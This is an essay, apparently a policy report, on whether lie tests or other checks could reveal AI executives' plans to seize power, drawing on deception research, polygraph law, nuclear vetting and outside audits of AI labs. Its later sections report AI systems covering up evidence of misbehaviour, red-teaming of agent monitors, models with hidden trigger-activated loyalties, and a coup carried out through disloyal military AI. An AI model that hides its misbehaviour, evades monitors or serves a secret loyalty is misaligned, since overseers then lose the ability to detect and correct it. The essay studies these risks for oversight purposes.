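| A present secret plan | "Are you working with anyone to take control of the model?" | Sometimes detect recognition of the plan, if the examiner guesses its details |
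| A conditional disposition (what someone would do if circumstances changed) | "Would you respect democratic values if AGI gave you great power?" | At most, show whether the person believes the answer |
| Future conduct | "Will you let outsiders test your next model?" | At most, show what the person now expects to do |

The students who planned a mock attack on Houston reacted to the city's name because they had already chosen it. A leader who has not yet decided what to do has no such detail in memory for a test to find.

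In 2008 the Pentagon asked JASON, a group of scientists who advise the US government, whether any technology could detect an intention to do harm. *Quest for Truth* (Keller-McNulty, Breaker and colleagues, 2008) advised the Pentagon to distinguish between desire, intent and a decision to act. For example, an AI executive might enjoy the thought of ruling a country without intending to, or intend to take over some day without having decided to start. The group found no scientific evidence that any method could infer future behaviour. The group said detecting intent was "simply not feasible today", even when the examiner and the suspect shared a culture.

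Later EEG experiments studied mock plots and brain activity in the seconds before a lie. They don't show that EEG can predict what someone will do in a situation they have never faced.

Keller-McNulty and colleagues also described an American airport programme whose officers chose passengers for extra checks based on their behaviour. According to media reports, police arrested 1% to 2% of those passengers, but for things like drugs, weapons and outstanding warrants rather than terrorism. The researchers objected to counting these arrests as successes at detecting intent, and asked whether stopping people at random in an American city would have produced a different result. An AI company could make the same mistake if it tested its staff for plans to seize power and counted admissions of minor security lapses as successes.

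### Why a sincere answer can mislead

Someone who promises to respect democratic values may have an unusual idea of what they are. A leader who ignores a court ruling because he thinks the judges are corrupt may believe he is defending democracy. Written promises can also be open to interpretation. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) examined commitments that AI companies made in 2023 and found the wording often so vague that it was unclear what a company had to do. Eleven companies, including Apple, Meta and Nvidia, scored 0% on one commitment. The scores came from public information, so a zero doesn't prove that a company did nothing. But if outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept a written promise, they would learn little from confirming that its chief executive was sincere when he made it.

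People can also be wrong about themselves. Cephos's expert in the Semrau case accepted that a scan could show only what a person believed on the day of the test. Suppose that 10 out of 100 AI leaders would seize power if they had the chance, but only two of them know this about themselves. A perfect lie detector would catch those two and clear the other 98 leaders, including eight who sincerely but wrongly believe they would refuse. About 8% of the cleared leaders would seize power if they had the chance, compared with 10% of the original group. The test would be far more useful if most of the ten knew what they would do, but nobody knows the real proportion.

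Pressure can change a leader's aims without changing his character. Forethought warns that a war, or the threat of one, could lead an army to deploy AI systems without proper safeguards. The official who approves this may have sincerely promised a year earlier not to. Leaders also have ordinary reasons to want obedient AI. In another of Forethought's scenarios, managers reject extra ethical limits on an AI engineer because the limits would slow its work. The system will then carry out unethical orders as long as they are legal, including orders that could later make a coup possible, even if everyone at the company could truthfully deny planning one.

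A group can do something that most of its members oppose. Imagine three directors who agree to sell a model to the army only if the sale is both legal and safe. The first thinks it is legal but unsafe, the second thinks it is safe but illegal, and the third thinks it is both. If they vote on each point separately, they find the sale legal and safe by two to one each time, and the company sells the model. Two of the three could have said the day before that they opposed the sale and passed a perfect lie test.

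### How well intentions predict behaviour

Psychologists have spent decades measuring how often people do what they say they intend to do, mostly for exercise and other healthy habits. *Beyond the cross‐section* describes two main approaches. Some researchers calculate how much of the variation in people's behaviour is explained by their intentions, while others count how many people follow through.

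By the first measure, intentions explain between 18% and 23% of the variation in behaviour, according to the reviews cited in *Understanding the intention-behavior gap*. *Inconsistency between words and deeds* (Yang, Li and Liu, 2025) pooled 92 studies of exercise with 47,548 participants and found a correlation of 0.41 between intention and behaviour, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. If both follow a bell curve, a person whose intention to exercise is stronger than average has about a 63% chance of exercising more than average, compared with 50% if intention and behaviour were unrelated.

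Results on the other measure are similar. Roughly half of people who intend to take up a healthy habit don't do it, according to research cited in *Feeling connected but dissimilar to one's future self reduces the intention-behavior gap*. *From Intention to Enactment* followed Chinese undergraduates and found that more than a third of those who intended to exercise regularly didn't report doing so later. Students who had made specific plans, or who already exercised out of habit, were more likely to act on their intention.

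We can't use these figures to estimate how likely an AI developer is to break a promise. People skip exercise because they are tired or busy, while a chief executive has a large staff to carry out his intentions. Most of the research concerns people who mean to do something and then don't. With AI developers, the greater worry is someone who intends no harm now and causes it later, and exercise studies provide little evidence of how often that happens. They do show that a sincere statement of intent is a fairly weak guide to behaviour, even when the behaviour is simple, legal and good for the person.

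Intentions are much easier to measure than actions, so the difference between them is easy to forget. In *Expressing intentions is not climate action*, Dablander, Lange and colleagues (2025) criticised a study of nearly 8,000 people that claimed in its title that certain methods "motivate action" on climate change. The study had measured what people said they intended to do.

### Deceiving people with the truth

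Most lie tests look for false statements, but a person can also deceive with a true one. Volz, Vogeley and colleagues (2015), in *The neural basis of deception in strategic interactions*, scanned 34 volunteers while they played 90 rounds of a game. In each round, the volunteer saw how much two options would pay each player, then sent the other player a message saying which option would pay him more. The other player chose without knowing the amounts. Before the next round, the volunteer said which option she expected him to choose. The researchers counted a true message as deception if she expected him not to follow it.

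Volunteers sent false messages 42.8% of the time. Including the true messages that the researchers classed as deceptive raised the figure to 65.9%. In the rounds where one player's gain was the other's loss, the researchers classed 59% of the true messages as deceptive. Afterwards, 63% of the volunteers said they hadn't felt that they were really lying.

An examiner who compares lies with truths would treat a true but misleading statement as honest. For example, a developer who gave a foreign government's contractor access to a model could truthfully say that he had never given the government itself access. He might feel little guilt about the answer, and he wouldn't have to invent anything.

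The scans suggested that this might be detectable. Both false messages and deceptive true ones produced more activity than honest messages did in the right temporo-parietal junction, an area towards the back of the brain that people use to work out what others are thinking. Volunteers also took longer to send either kind of deceptive message (about 2.6 seconds) than an honest one (2.45 seconds). Volz and colleagues concluded that brain activity can reveal an intention to deceive even when the statement is true.

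That conclusion goes too far for a test of individuals. The brain differences were group averages, and the researchers did not try to identify deception by any one person. Their definition of deception is also doubtful because it includes an honest player who expects not to be believed. In some rounds the same option was better for both players, so volunteers who misled the other player would usually lose money themselves. They still expected the other player to ignore 32% of their true messages in those rounds, so some of this supposed deception may have been distrust or confusion. An honest executive facing a suspicious inspector would also be thinking hard about what the inspector believed.

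### The case for narrow questions

A lie test is probably best used for questions like "Have you secretly given anyone access to the model?" The person knows the answer and doesn't have to predict his own behaviour. Investigators may also later find evidence of whether he lied, which would help them learn how often the test is wrong.

Questions like this could even help guard against a coup, because a leader has to take steps before he can seize power. According to Forethought, he might order AI systems to be made loyal to him or give himself access that nobody else has. An examiner could ask regularly whether he had done either. The answers wouldn't show what he wants, but they might reveal preparations while other people could still stop him.

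The Chemical Weapons Convention already gives inspectors the right to question staff, as *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* points out. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) lists interviews with AI staff as highly feasible within a year, and recommends holding them in a neutral place with guarantees for the employees' safety. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* suggests agreeing on a narrow range of questions beforehand to protect a company's secrets. It adds that employees who conspire to lie may struggle to do so convincingly.

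Testing everyone who would have to know a secret could make even a mediocre lie detector useful. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a company has secretly handed over a model, and that five employees would all know if it had. The Defense Department estimates that the polygraph catches 59% of liars and clears 92% of truthful people. At those rates, all five employees would pass only about 1% of the time if they were lying, and 66% of the time if they were telling the truth. Five passes would therefore lower the observer's suspicion from 10% to about 0.2%. But even if all five were truthful, at least one would fail about a third of the time.

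This calculation assumes that the test's errors are independent and that nobody has learned to beat it. If training reduced the sensitivity to 33%, five passes would still lower the suspicion to about 2%, which is useful. But conspirators would probably train together, and a technique that worked for one might work for all, in which case five passes would be little better evidence than one.

Forethought also warns that a chief executive could need no human conspirators, because AI systems could create secret loyalties without anyone else knowing. All five employees could then honestly deny knowing about them, and the observer would have to rely on testing the chief executive alone. At the original error rates, passing that test would lower the observer's suspicion only to about 5%.

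The wording of the question also matters. An engineer who once let her husband try an unreleased model may react strongly when asked whether she has secretly given anyone access, even though she is no spy. It would be much clearer to ask whether she has copied the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a computer outside the company since January. But that question would miss someone who gave an outsider a password instead.

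If someone has definitely stolen a model, investigators could instead use a concealed information test, perhaps on the name of the server the thief used. But the engineers who maintain that server and the security staff who investigated the theft would also have reason to react to its name.

Even a correct pass would cover only events before the test. A developer can truthfully say on Monday that nobody outside the company has the model, then give it to an outsider on Tuesday. The examiner would have to keep repeating the test, and each repeat would give honest people another chance to fail. If the polygraph wrongly flags 8% of honest people and its errors are random, an honest employee who takes it once a year has a 57% chance of failing at least once in ten years.

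## Who could require such a test, and would others trust the result?

In the United States, the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988 generally bars private AI companies from asking their employees to take a lie test. It may also stop a company from advertising that its chief executive has passed one. The federal government, however, can test staff at companies that sell to the Pentagon. Even a legal test would have to convince outsiders, who would want to know who ran it and whether the company was hiding other results.

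### The American ban and its exemptions

Under the Act, an employer can't require, request or even suggest a lie-detector test, and can't punish anyone for refusing one. It also can't "use, accept, refer to, or inquire concerning" the results of a test that an employee took elsewhere. The ban protects job applicants as well as staff, and nobody can sign these rights away in an employment contract. The Labor Department's rules, *Application of the Employee Polygraph Protection Act of 1988* (eCFR, 1991), apply the Act to virtually all private employers, including foreign companies operating in the United States. Those rules were still in force in August 2026.

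No Lie MRI told potential clients that the ban didn't apply to its scans because fMRI measures the brain directly, while a polygraph measures the autonomic nervous system, which controls functions such as sweating and heart rate. But the Act makes no such distinction. It defines a lie detector as a polygraph, a voice stress analyser or "any other similar device" used to judge a person's honesty. Greely called the company's argument frivolous in *Neuroscience-Based Lie Detection*. The ACLU, a civil liberties group, worries that cheap brain-reading devices will tempt employers, and it too cites the Act as an obstacle to using them.

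Software that judges typed answers may be legal, however. The Labor Department doesn't count written "honesty" tests as lie detectors, even when a machine scores them.

The Act's exemptions most relevant to an AI company differ in who gives the test and what kind of test it is.

| Who gives the test | Whom they may test | Does the Act allow a brain scan? |
|---|---|---|
| A private company | An employee it reasonably suspects of involvement in a specific theft, act of sabotage or similar loss | No, only a polygraph |
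| The federal government, for counterintelligence | Employees of Pentagon contractors | Yes |
| The federal government, for intelligence or counterintelligence | Contractors' employees whose work involves top-secret information | Yes |
| Any government | Its own employees | Yes |

If someone stole a model, the company could ask an employee to take a polygraph test if the employee had access to the model and the company had reason to suspect them. It couldn't test everyone to find out whether a theft had occurred. It would have to show the employee every question in writing beforehand, which is fair but can also help a dishonest employee. It couldn't fire someone based on the polygraph results alone, though the grounds for the original suspicion can count as the further evidence it needs.

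The Pentagon exemption matters because several frontier AI companies have sold their models to the military. The U.S. Code's *Exemptions* (2024) allows the government to test "any employee of any contractor" of the Defense Department, but only those employees of FBI contractors who work on the FBI's contract. On a plain reading, a single Pentagon contract could therefore expose a company's whole staff to government lie tests, including brain scans.

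But the company still couldn't give the tests itself, and the government could give them only for counterintelligence, which the Labor Department defines as protection against spying, sabotage, terrorism and assassination on behalf of a foreign government or another organisation or person. Asking "Are you a spy?" clearly fits that purpose, but asking "Would you respect democratic values if AGI gave you great power?" probably doesn't. A private company investigating a theft couldn't ask the second question either, because the Act forbids its examiner to ask about political beliefs.

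State law can be stricter. Greely found that about half the states had passed their own versions of the Act that cover most or all state and local government employees. Some states allow only licensed examiners to give lie tests but license only polygraph examiners, so they may have banned fMRI tests unintentionally.

### Rules on brain data and emotions

The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. Lying isn't an emotion, so the ban doesn't obviously cover lie detectors. But in its *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering systems that infer intentions from biometric data, in which it includes EEG recordings. It also lists lie detectors among the uses of emotion recognition.

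The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* treats the question as less settled. The Act's definition of an "emotion recognition system" mentions intentions, but the ban mentions only emotions. The Dutch data protection authority agrees with the Commission. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, points out that the Commission's guidelines are not binding, so a court could still adopt the narrower reading.

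An AI company might argue that testing its staff for dangerous intentions falls under the safety exception, because a misused model could kill people. The Commission would probably be hard to persuade, because it limits the exception to what is strictly necessary to protect life and health, and asks whether a less intrusive method would work. Protecting a model from theft wouldn't qualify, because the exception doesn't cover property.

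The ban also has gaps. It applies only to AI systems, so an examiner could still read a polygraph chart without AI. It doesn't cover software that analyses written text, the same kind of test that American rules may allow. And the Act doesn't apply to AI that governments or companies use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. The European Union amended the Act in July 2026 but left the ban on inferring emotions at work unchanged. It postponed the stricter rules for emotion recognition elsewhere to December 2027.

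France has a simpler and stronger rule. Since 2011 its Civil Code has allowed brain imaging only for medicine, scientific research and expert evidence in court, and only with the person's written consent. In 2021 parliament excluded functional imaging from expert evidence. A French AI company therefore couldn't commission an fMRI lie test of its founder, even if he volunteered, unless the test was part of genuine research.

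American states have mostly treated brain recordings as a matter of consumer privacy. Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025, with Connecticut's change taking effect in July 2026. California's law gives employees some control over how a company uses their neural data, but it doesn't ban lie tests. Colorado's and Connecticut's laws don't protect people as employees at all. Kraft and Giordano describe a proposal for a federal law against the misuse of brain data by employers, modelled on the 2008 law on genetic information.

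### India's experience

In June 2008 a court in Pune, India, convicted Aditi Sharma of murdering her former fiancé with arsenic, based partly on an EEG test she had agreed to take. She sat silently with electrodes on her head while investigators read out statements about the crime, some in the first person, such as "I bought arsenic." The test's developers said their software could tell whether someone had lived through an event or merely heard about it. The judge accepted the result as support for the other evidence and sentenced Sharma to life in prison.

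Later that year a panel led by the director of India's national institute for mental health and neuroscience concluded that the method was unscientific and that courts shouldn't use it as evidence. The Bombay High Court released Sharma on bail while she appealed.

India's Supreme Court ruled in *Selvi v. State of Karnataka* (2010) that investigators can't force anyone to take a polygraph test, an EEG test of this kind or "narcoanalysis", which is questioning under a sedative. The judges held that forced testing violates the rights against self-incrimination and to personal liberty. Suspects may still volunteer, but the results can't be used as evidence, because suspects don't consciously control their responses. Prosecutors can use physical evidence that a voluntary test leads them to, such as a hidden weapon. The court reaffirmed the ruling in June 2025, when it set aside a lower court's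 order accepting a police plan to give narcoanalysis tests to all the suspects in a case.

*Selvi* depends on the difference between forcing someone to take a test and asking them to, which is much less clear in practice. Sharma consented while the police suspected her of murder. An engineer whose employer invites her to take a test will reasonably worry about what happens if she refuses. The American law therefore forbids employers to ask. The EU gave a similar reason for its ban, that workers have too little power to refuse freely.

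### Who controls the test

A chief executive who wants to prove his good intentions can arrange his own test. Farah, Hutchinson and colleagues (2014) note that companies marketed fMRI lie tests partly as a way to protect personal reputations. Whoever arranges the test can influence the result without faking anything.

An AI company's chief executive can start by choosing the examiner. An examiner who wants more business from AI companies has a reason not to fail their chief executives. Laken tested Semrau for free but stood to gain if the courts accepted the scans.

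The choice of questions matters at least as much. A leader who considers his plans a good use of the technology could truthfully answer no to "Do you intend to misuse this technology?" He could also avoid the one subject that worries outsiders, or answer twenty questions and publish only the nineteen on which he did well.

Someone also has to decide how strong a reaction counts as a failure. Suppose an observer thinks there is a 10% chance that a leader is lying. If the leader passes a polygraph at the National Research Council's "suspicious" threshold, which fails people for weaker reactions, that chance drops to about 2.6%. A pass at the "friendly" threshold lowers it only to about 8%. A company could publish a pass at the friendly threshold and truthfully add that the test wrongly fails fewer than one honest person in 200.

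The leader can also choose when to publish. He might take the test before a sensitive project begins, then release the result a year later when a parliament is debating whether to regulate him.

An outside body could remove most of these choices by appointing the examiner, recording the questions and threshold before the test, and publishing the result either way. Medical journals adopted a similar remedy when drug companies published favourable trials and withheld the others. They now require researchers to register a trial before it starts.

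American law would make it harder to share polygraph results. Under the Employee Polygraph Protection Act, an examiner may give the results only to the person tested, anyone he names in writing, the employer that requested the test, and a court or agency with a court order. A leader could name the outside body. But his promise to let the company publish a failure might not be enforceable, because nobody can waive the Act's protections by contract. Read literally, the Act would also stop the company from publishing a pass, since an employer can't "refer to" an employee's result, so the leader would have to announce it himself. A court might apply the rule less strictly to a boss who volunteered.

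Rival governments would have a harder time agreeing on an examiner, because each would suspect the other's examiner of favoring its own side. A foreign examiner could also extract secrets, using an EEG test like the one in the mock terrorism experiment to learn where a company keeps its models or which technique it used to train them.

### What a published pass is worth

A company that tests its leaders privately and publishes only the passes risks as little as Semrau did with his secret scans.

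How much hidden failures weaken a published pass depends mainly on how many times the leader could take the test. Suppose a test catches 90% of liars and clears 90% of truthful people, its errors are random, and an observer initially thinks there is a 10% chance that the leader is lying. The leader keeps taking the test until he passes or runs out of attempts, then publishes any pass and hides the failures.

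| Attempts available | Chance that a guilty leader gets a pass to publish | Observer's suspicion after seeing the pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1.2% |
| 2 | 19% | 2.1% |
| 5 | 41% | 4.4% |
| 10 | 65% | 6.7% |
| 20 | 88% | 8.9% |

An innocent leader will almost certainly pass within two attempts. With enough attempts, a guilty leader will almost certainly pass too, so the observer learns almost nothing from a published pass. A weaker test loses its value faster as attempts increase. At the Defense Department's error rates for the polygraph, a pass from someone allowed five attempts would lower the observer's suspicion only to about 9%, compared with 5% for a single attempt.

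If a test tends to make the same errors each time, a guilty leader would gain less by retaking it. But he can change the examiner, rewrite the questions or switch from a polygraph to EEG, and each change gives him another chance to pass.

The observer also wouldn't know how many attempts there had been. The statement "our chief executive passed an independent test" is compatible with every row of the table, so a careful reader would have to assume one of the lower rows. This is unfair to a leader who took the test only once, and he couldn't prove it afterwards.

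Hiding failures does much less damage when everyone takes exactly one test. A pass is then as informative as it should be, and outsiders can guess that anyone who stays silent failed. Silence is harder to interpret when some people refuse to be tested. Suppose 10 of 100 AI leaders are guilty. Half of the guilty and half of the innocent take the test once, and those who pass say so. On average, 41 leaders announce a pass, and about one in 80 of them is guilty. Of the 59 who say nothing, about 16% are guilty, compared with 10% of the original group, so a leader who fails can hide fairly easily among those who never took the test.

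### Testing the people at the top

Institutions usually give lie tests to people under their authority. An agency tests its officers and police test suspects, but the people most able to misuse frontier AI have few or no superiors to test them.

A company's board is the obvious body to test its chief executive. But if he is an employee, the Act appears to protect him from his board just as it protects a junior engineer from her manager. It probably doesn't protect a director who has no other job at the company, or a founder who is only a shareholder. But a founder with a majority of the votes could replace any director who proposed the test.

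Congress could pass a law requiring the leaders of AI companies to take a brain-scan lie detection test. Kraft and Giordano describe several constitutional objections to which such a law might be open. In *Schmerber v. California* (1966), the Supreme Court allowed police to take a suspect's blood but remarked that judging guilt from forced physiological tests would "evoke the spirit and history of the Fifth Amendment", which protects people from having to testify against themselves. Some scholars also compare a brain scan to the heat camera in *Kyllo v. United States* (2001), in which the Court held that police needed a warrant to scan a house from the street.

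Neither case settles the matter. The right against self-incrimination concerns criminal cases, and licensing a company to train AI is not a criminal matter. The Court has also let police take DNA from people they arrest, partly because the DNA helps show how dangerous a person is. Kraft and Giordano think the same reasoning could one day be used to justify brain tests.

Requiring a head of state to take the test would be even harder. The examiners in a president's own government work for him, and the White House already paused their tests during the Pentagon's leak investigation. An opposition party could demand a test but couldn't enforce it. Foreign governments could make a test a condition of a treaty, but the president could object, perhaps sincerely, that he has secrets to protect.

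A refusal would therefore be weak evidence of guilt. On a test with 90% specificity, an innocent leader would have a one-in-ten chance of failing, which could end his career. Someone who knew the error rates might refuse for that reason alone. Refusal would be stronger evidence if honest people had little to fear from the test, but no existing test is accurate enough for that.

### A tool for rulers, or a check on them?

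Some people who worry about AI think nobody should build better mind-reading technology, mainly because it would help dictators more than anyone else. A dictator can deal with a few rebels at a time, but he is in danger when many people discover that they all want him gone. If he could regularly test officials for doubts about him, he could remove the doubters before they found one another. People have also saved lives by lying to brutal governments, and accurate lie detection would take that protection away.

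The objection is especially strong for AI-enabled coups, because a test that outsiders hoped would prevent a coup might help someone carry one out. A leader who could use it to find out in advance which soldiers and civil servants would refuse his orders wouldn't need to wait for AI to replace them.

Supporters reply that the same technology could expose the powerful. Voters could use it to check whether candidates had taken bribes, and an accurate test could free people imprisoned for crimes they didn't commit. On this view, honest people without money or influence have the most to gain, because nobody has to believe them now.

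Critics answer that powerful people would refuse to be tested. They could cite national security or trade secrets, or insist on using a device they had adjusted themselves. Who gets tested would then depend on who already holds power when the technology arrives, which inside an AI company is the management.

Employees who disagree with management would be at particular risk. A question such as "Have you discussed our safety problems with anyone outside the company?" would expose someone who had reported a danger to a regulator as well as someone who was selling secrets. An engineer who expected that question might report nothing, and outsiders would then know less about what the company's leaders were doing.

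## What can be checked instead of intent?

An AI company can make its leaders' intentions matter less by requiring at least two people for any dangerous action and by recording what everyone does. If opening a bank vault takes two people, the bank has less need to know whether either of them wants to rob it. Since the 1960s, the United States has guarded its nuclear weapons partly with a two-person rule, while also vetting the people who work with them.

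### How nuclear programmes vet people

The Defense Department's Personnel Reliability Program covers people who guard, maintain, transport or launch nuclear weapons. Before anyone starts the job, an official reviews their background investigation, medical history and service record. The Energy Department's Human Reliability Program covers people with access to nuclear explosives or to large amounts of weapons-grade material. It recertifies each person every year, after reviews by a supervisor, medical staff, a manager and security officials, and tests people at random for drugs and alcohol.

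People's circumstances change after they are hired, so both programmes rely on continuing evaluation. Staff must report their own problems, such as heavy drinking or a new medicine that makes them drowsy, as well as worrying behaviour by colleagues. A supervisor can take someone off nuclear work the same day. Under the Energy Department's rules, a temporary removal is a precaution and doesn't mean the person is unfit for the job. A false alarm therefore usually takes an innocent person off nuclear duties for a while, without suggesting that he is a liar, as a failed lie test would.

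Someone who means harm might still pass all the reviews, so a two-person rule also applies. Nobody may be alone with a nuclear weapon, and each of the two people present must know the task well enough to notice if the other does something wrong. In a missile launch centre, two officers have to turn their keys at the same moment, and the switches are too far apart for one person to reach both.

These rules apply to the people who carry out an order, but not to the president. The president alone can order a nuclear strike and doesn't go through the reliability programme. In 1973 Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a launch officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from a sane president. The Air Force took him off the course and later discharged him. An AI company that copied the nuclear system could easily exempt its leaders too.

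### Do the nuclear programmes work?

Nobody has measured how many dangerous people the vetting programmes catch or miss. As far as the public knows, no insider has stolen an American nuclear weapon or set one off without authority. That is encouraging, but guards, locks and codes also protect the weapons, and perhaps hardly anyone has tried. In the 1970s and 1980s the Defense Department removed several thousand people a year from a programme of around 100,000, often for abusing drugs or alcohol. So the vetting finds unreliable people, but nobody knows how many of them would have misused a weapon.

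The rules also work only if people follow them. In August 2007 an Air Force crew in North Dakota mistakenly loaded six nuclear-armed cruise missiles onto a bomber, which flew them to Louisiana. No one noticed for about a day and a half, because several people in a row had skipped checks that would have revealed the warheads.

Reporting by colleagues failed at a missile base in Montana. In 2014 the Air Force announced that dozens of launch officers there had cheated on proficiency tests or had known about the cheating and not reported it. Investigators discovered it by accident during a drugs inquiry. The officers had all passed the vetting and were supposed to report one another, but many apparently thought that everyone cheated and that reporting it would only hurt their friends.

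### Sharing control of a model

AI companies could adopt much of the vetting. They could check the backgrounds of staff with access to the most sensitive systems, repeat the checks regularly and move people to other work while investigating a concern. But they would have to define a concern carefully. A company that treated every foreign-born researcher as a suspect would flag a large part of its workforce and still miss a founder with no foreign ties who wanted power for himself.

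Companies can limit access to a model without judging anyone's character. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research institute RAND, recommends that companies keep all copies of a model's weights on a few closely monitored systems and reduce the number of people who can reach them. Forethought adds that a company's security should protect against even its own senior executives. This is much harder to achieve because executives usually decide who gets access.

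A company could require a second person to approve any copying of the weights or any change to the code that trains a new model. If five of its 1,000 staff are wrongdoers and it picks the approver at random, a wrongdoer has a 0.4% chance of getting another wrongdoer. With two approvers, the chance that both are wrongdoers is about 1 in 83,000. By comparison, one wrongdoer in ten would pass a lie test that catches 90% of liars.

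A busy approver may agree without reading the request, so the rule may not stop every improper one. The company can measure how often this happens by planting improper requests and counting how many are approved. If approvers reject all of 100 planted requests, the company can be 95% confident that they would approve no more than about 3% of similar ones. Researchers studying real suspects can seldom measure errors this way, because they seldom know for certain who lied.

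The approval rule fails if a wrongdoer can choose the approver. A chief executive could pick someone who owes him their job, or tell an engineer that the request is urgent and secret. An approver from another organisation would be harder to pressure.

When approval fails, access records help investigators find out what happened by showing who opened or copied a file and who changed the training code. Someone with enough authority could delete the records, so an outside body should hold a copy. AI systems may tamper with records too. In an October 2026 entry on its *Updates* page, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI, warned that companies should protect their monitoring tools as carefully as other critical security systems, because AI systems are starting to cover up evidence of misbehaviour.

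METR has also tested such monitoring by attacking it. In early 2026, one of its staff spent three weeks probing part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its internal AI agents and found several new weaknesses. METR and Redwood Research later did the same at OpenAI. OpenAI says it has fixed the flaws that affected systems in use, but METR has not verified this, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

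### Checking the AI systems themselves

A two-person rule achieves little if a leader can replace the second person with an obedient AI. Forethought therefore wants companies to train research AIs to refuse to bypass security or build secret loyalties into other models. Such a refusal would act as a check on the leader, like a launch officer's refusal to turn his key. But a leader who controls the training could remove the refusal, so outsiders would need to check that it was still there.

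Forethought recommends that auditors look for secret loyalties in the model, its training data and the code used to train it. A secretly loyal model might pass every ordinary test and help its master only when a particular phrase or situation triggered it. Auditors can't test every possible trigger, so they also look for suspicious examples in the data and for signs of a hidden aim in the model's internal workings.

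Researchers can test audits by building a model with a secret and asking auditors to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to pursue a hidden aim and asked four teams to identify it. The three teams that could examine the weights and training data succeeded. The fourth could only question the model, and failed. Four teams and one model are too few to establish an error rate, and a leader with a large AI workforce might hide a loyalty far better. But the result suggests that an audit is much more effective when the company gives auditors the model's weights and training data.

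An army would also have to audit most of what it buys. Tom Davidson, who co-wrote Forethought's paper, argues in the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* that a coup might succeed with 10% of military AI systems if the other 90% were built to do nothing in a constitutional crisis. Buying from several suppliers, as Forethought advises, would stop one company from controlling everything, but by Davidson's reasoning, one disloyal supplier out of ten could be enough for a coup unless the other systems actively defended the lawful government.

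### METR inside Anthropic

The most thorough outside look at a frontier AI company so far took place at Anthropic between August and October 2026. A METR team equal to about two and a half full-time staff spent eleven weeks there, interviewing about fifteen employees and studying internal data. The team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they wouldn't have been surprised if it was 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

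METR took no payment, but Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published report. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that the company "redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative" for its conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. METR could still state its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and describe them in general terms. Readers therefore know there is more evidence, but they have to trust METR's reading of it.

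The assessment still revealed a difference between Anthropic's public and private accounts that a lie test would probably have missed. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), a fuller private report put the central estimate just below two, with a note that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR, which read both versions, calculated 1.97 from one of the private report's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. The people who wrote the public statement may well have believed it, and could have said so sincerely in a scanner.

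The difference mattered because Anthropic had set itself a warning threshold for this kind of acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the company's July models posed little risk of catastrophe but found it plausible that they had crossed the threshold.

Anthropic also decided what METR could look at. Midway through, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. That division would have been useful evidence of the company's priorities without anyone having to ask its leaders what they intended. Outsiders can't judge whether the company had a good reason for dropping the check.

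### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR is too small, its staff are too close to people at the company, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it gives them. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of them. During the assessment, one team member discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

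METR has criticised Anthropic in public, however. In May, METR (2026) concluded that an earlier Anthropic risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a small and poorly framed staff survey. But METR also admits that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. An evaluator that depends on a company's goodwill has some reason to be lenient, much like a lie-test examiner who wants repeat business.

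Money creates a similar problem, because a company that pays its auditor can punish a harsh one by refusing to pay. AVERI, an auditing organisation that recently examined Google DeepMind, refuses cash from frontier AI companies and their executives, though it accepts free use of their models. The whole industry could pay for audits on a larger scale through a common fund, which would remove this threat. AVERI's Miles Brundage has raised the idea, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026).

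Secrecy is harder to solve. In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) points out that inspectors who can see enough to reassure a rival can usually also see something worth stealing. In 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year to check a ban on nuclear tests, and the United States wanted seven. The treaty they signed that year left out underground tests, which most needed inspection. Daley suggests designing inspections so that the inspected side can verify exactly what the inspectors collected and kept, but accepts that some information will always leak.

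Congress could subpoena the full evidence, including what Anthropic redacted. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) backs this proposal, though he praises the company for allowing the investigation. Lawmakers could then read the evidence without revealing it to competitors.

### Amodei's proposals

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for every frontier company to give outside evaluators lasting access similar to an employee's, and committed Anthropic to doing so. He compared these evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. The comparison has a weakness, because a bank can't remove its supervisors if it dislikes their findings.

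A law could remove that weakness. In November 2026, Amodei proposed legislation in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that would require evaluators inside the companies, risk assessments and outside testing, and would let the government block dangerous training. He also suggested that companies wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Forethought fears that each generation of AI might pass secret loyalties on to its successor. The wait could help prevent this by giving auditors time to examine a model before it influenced another.

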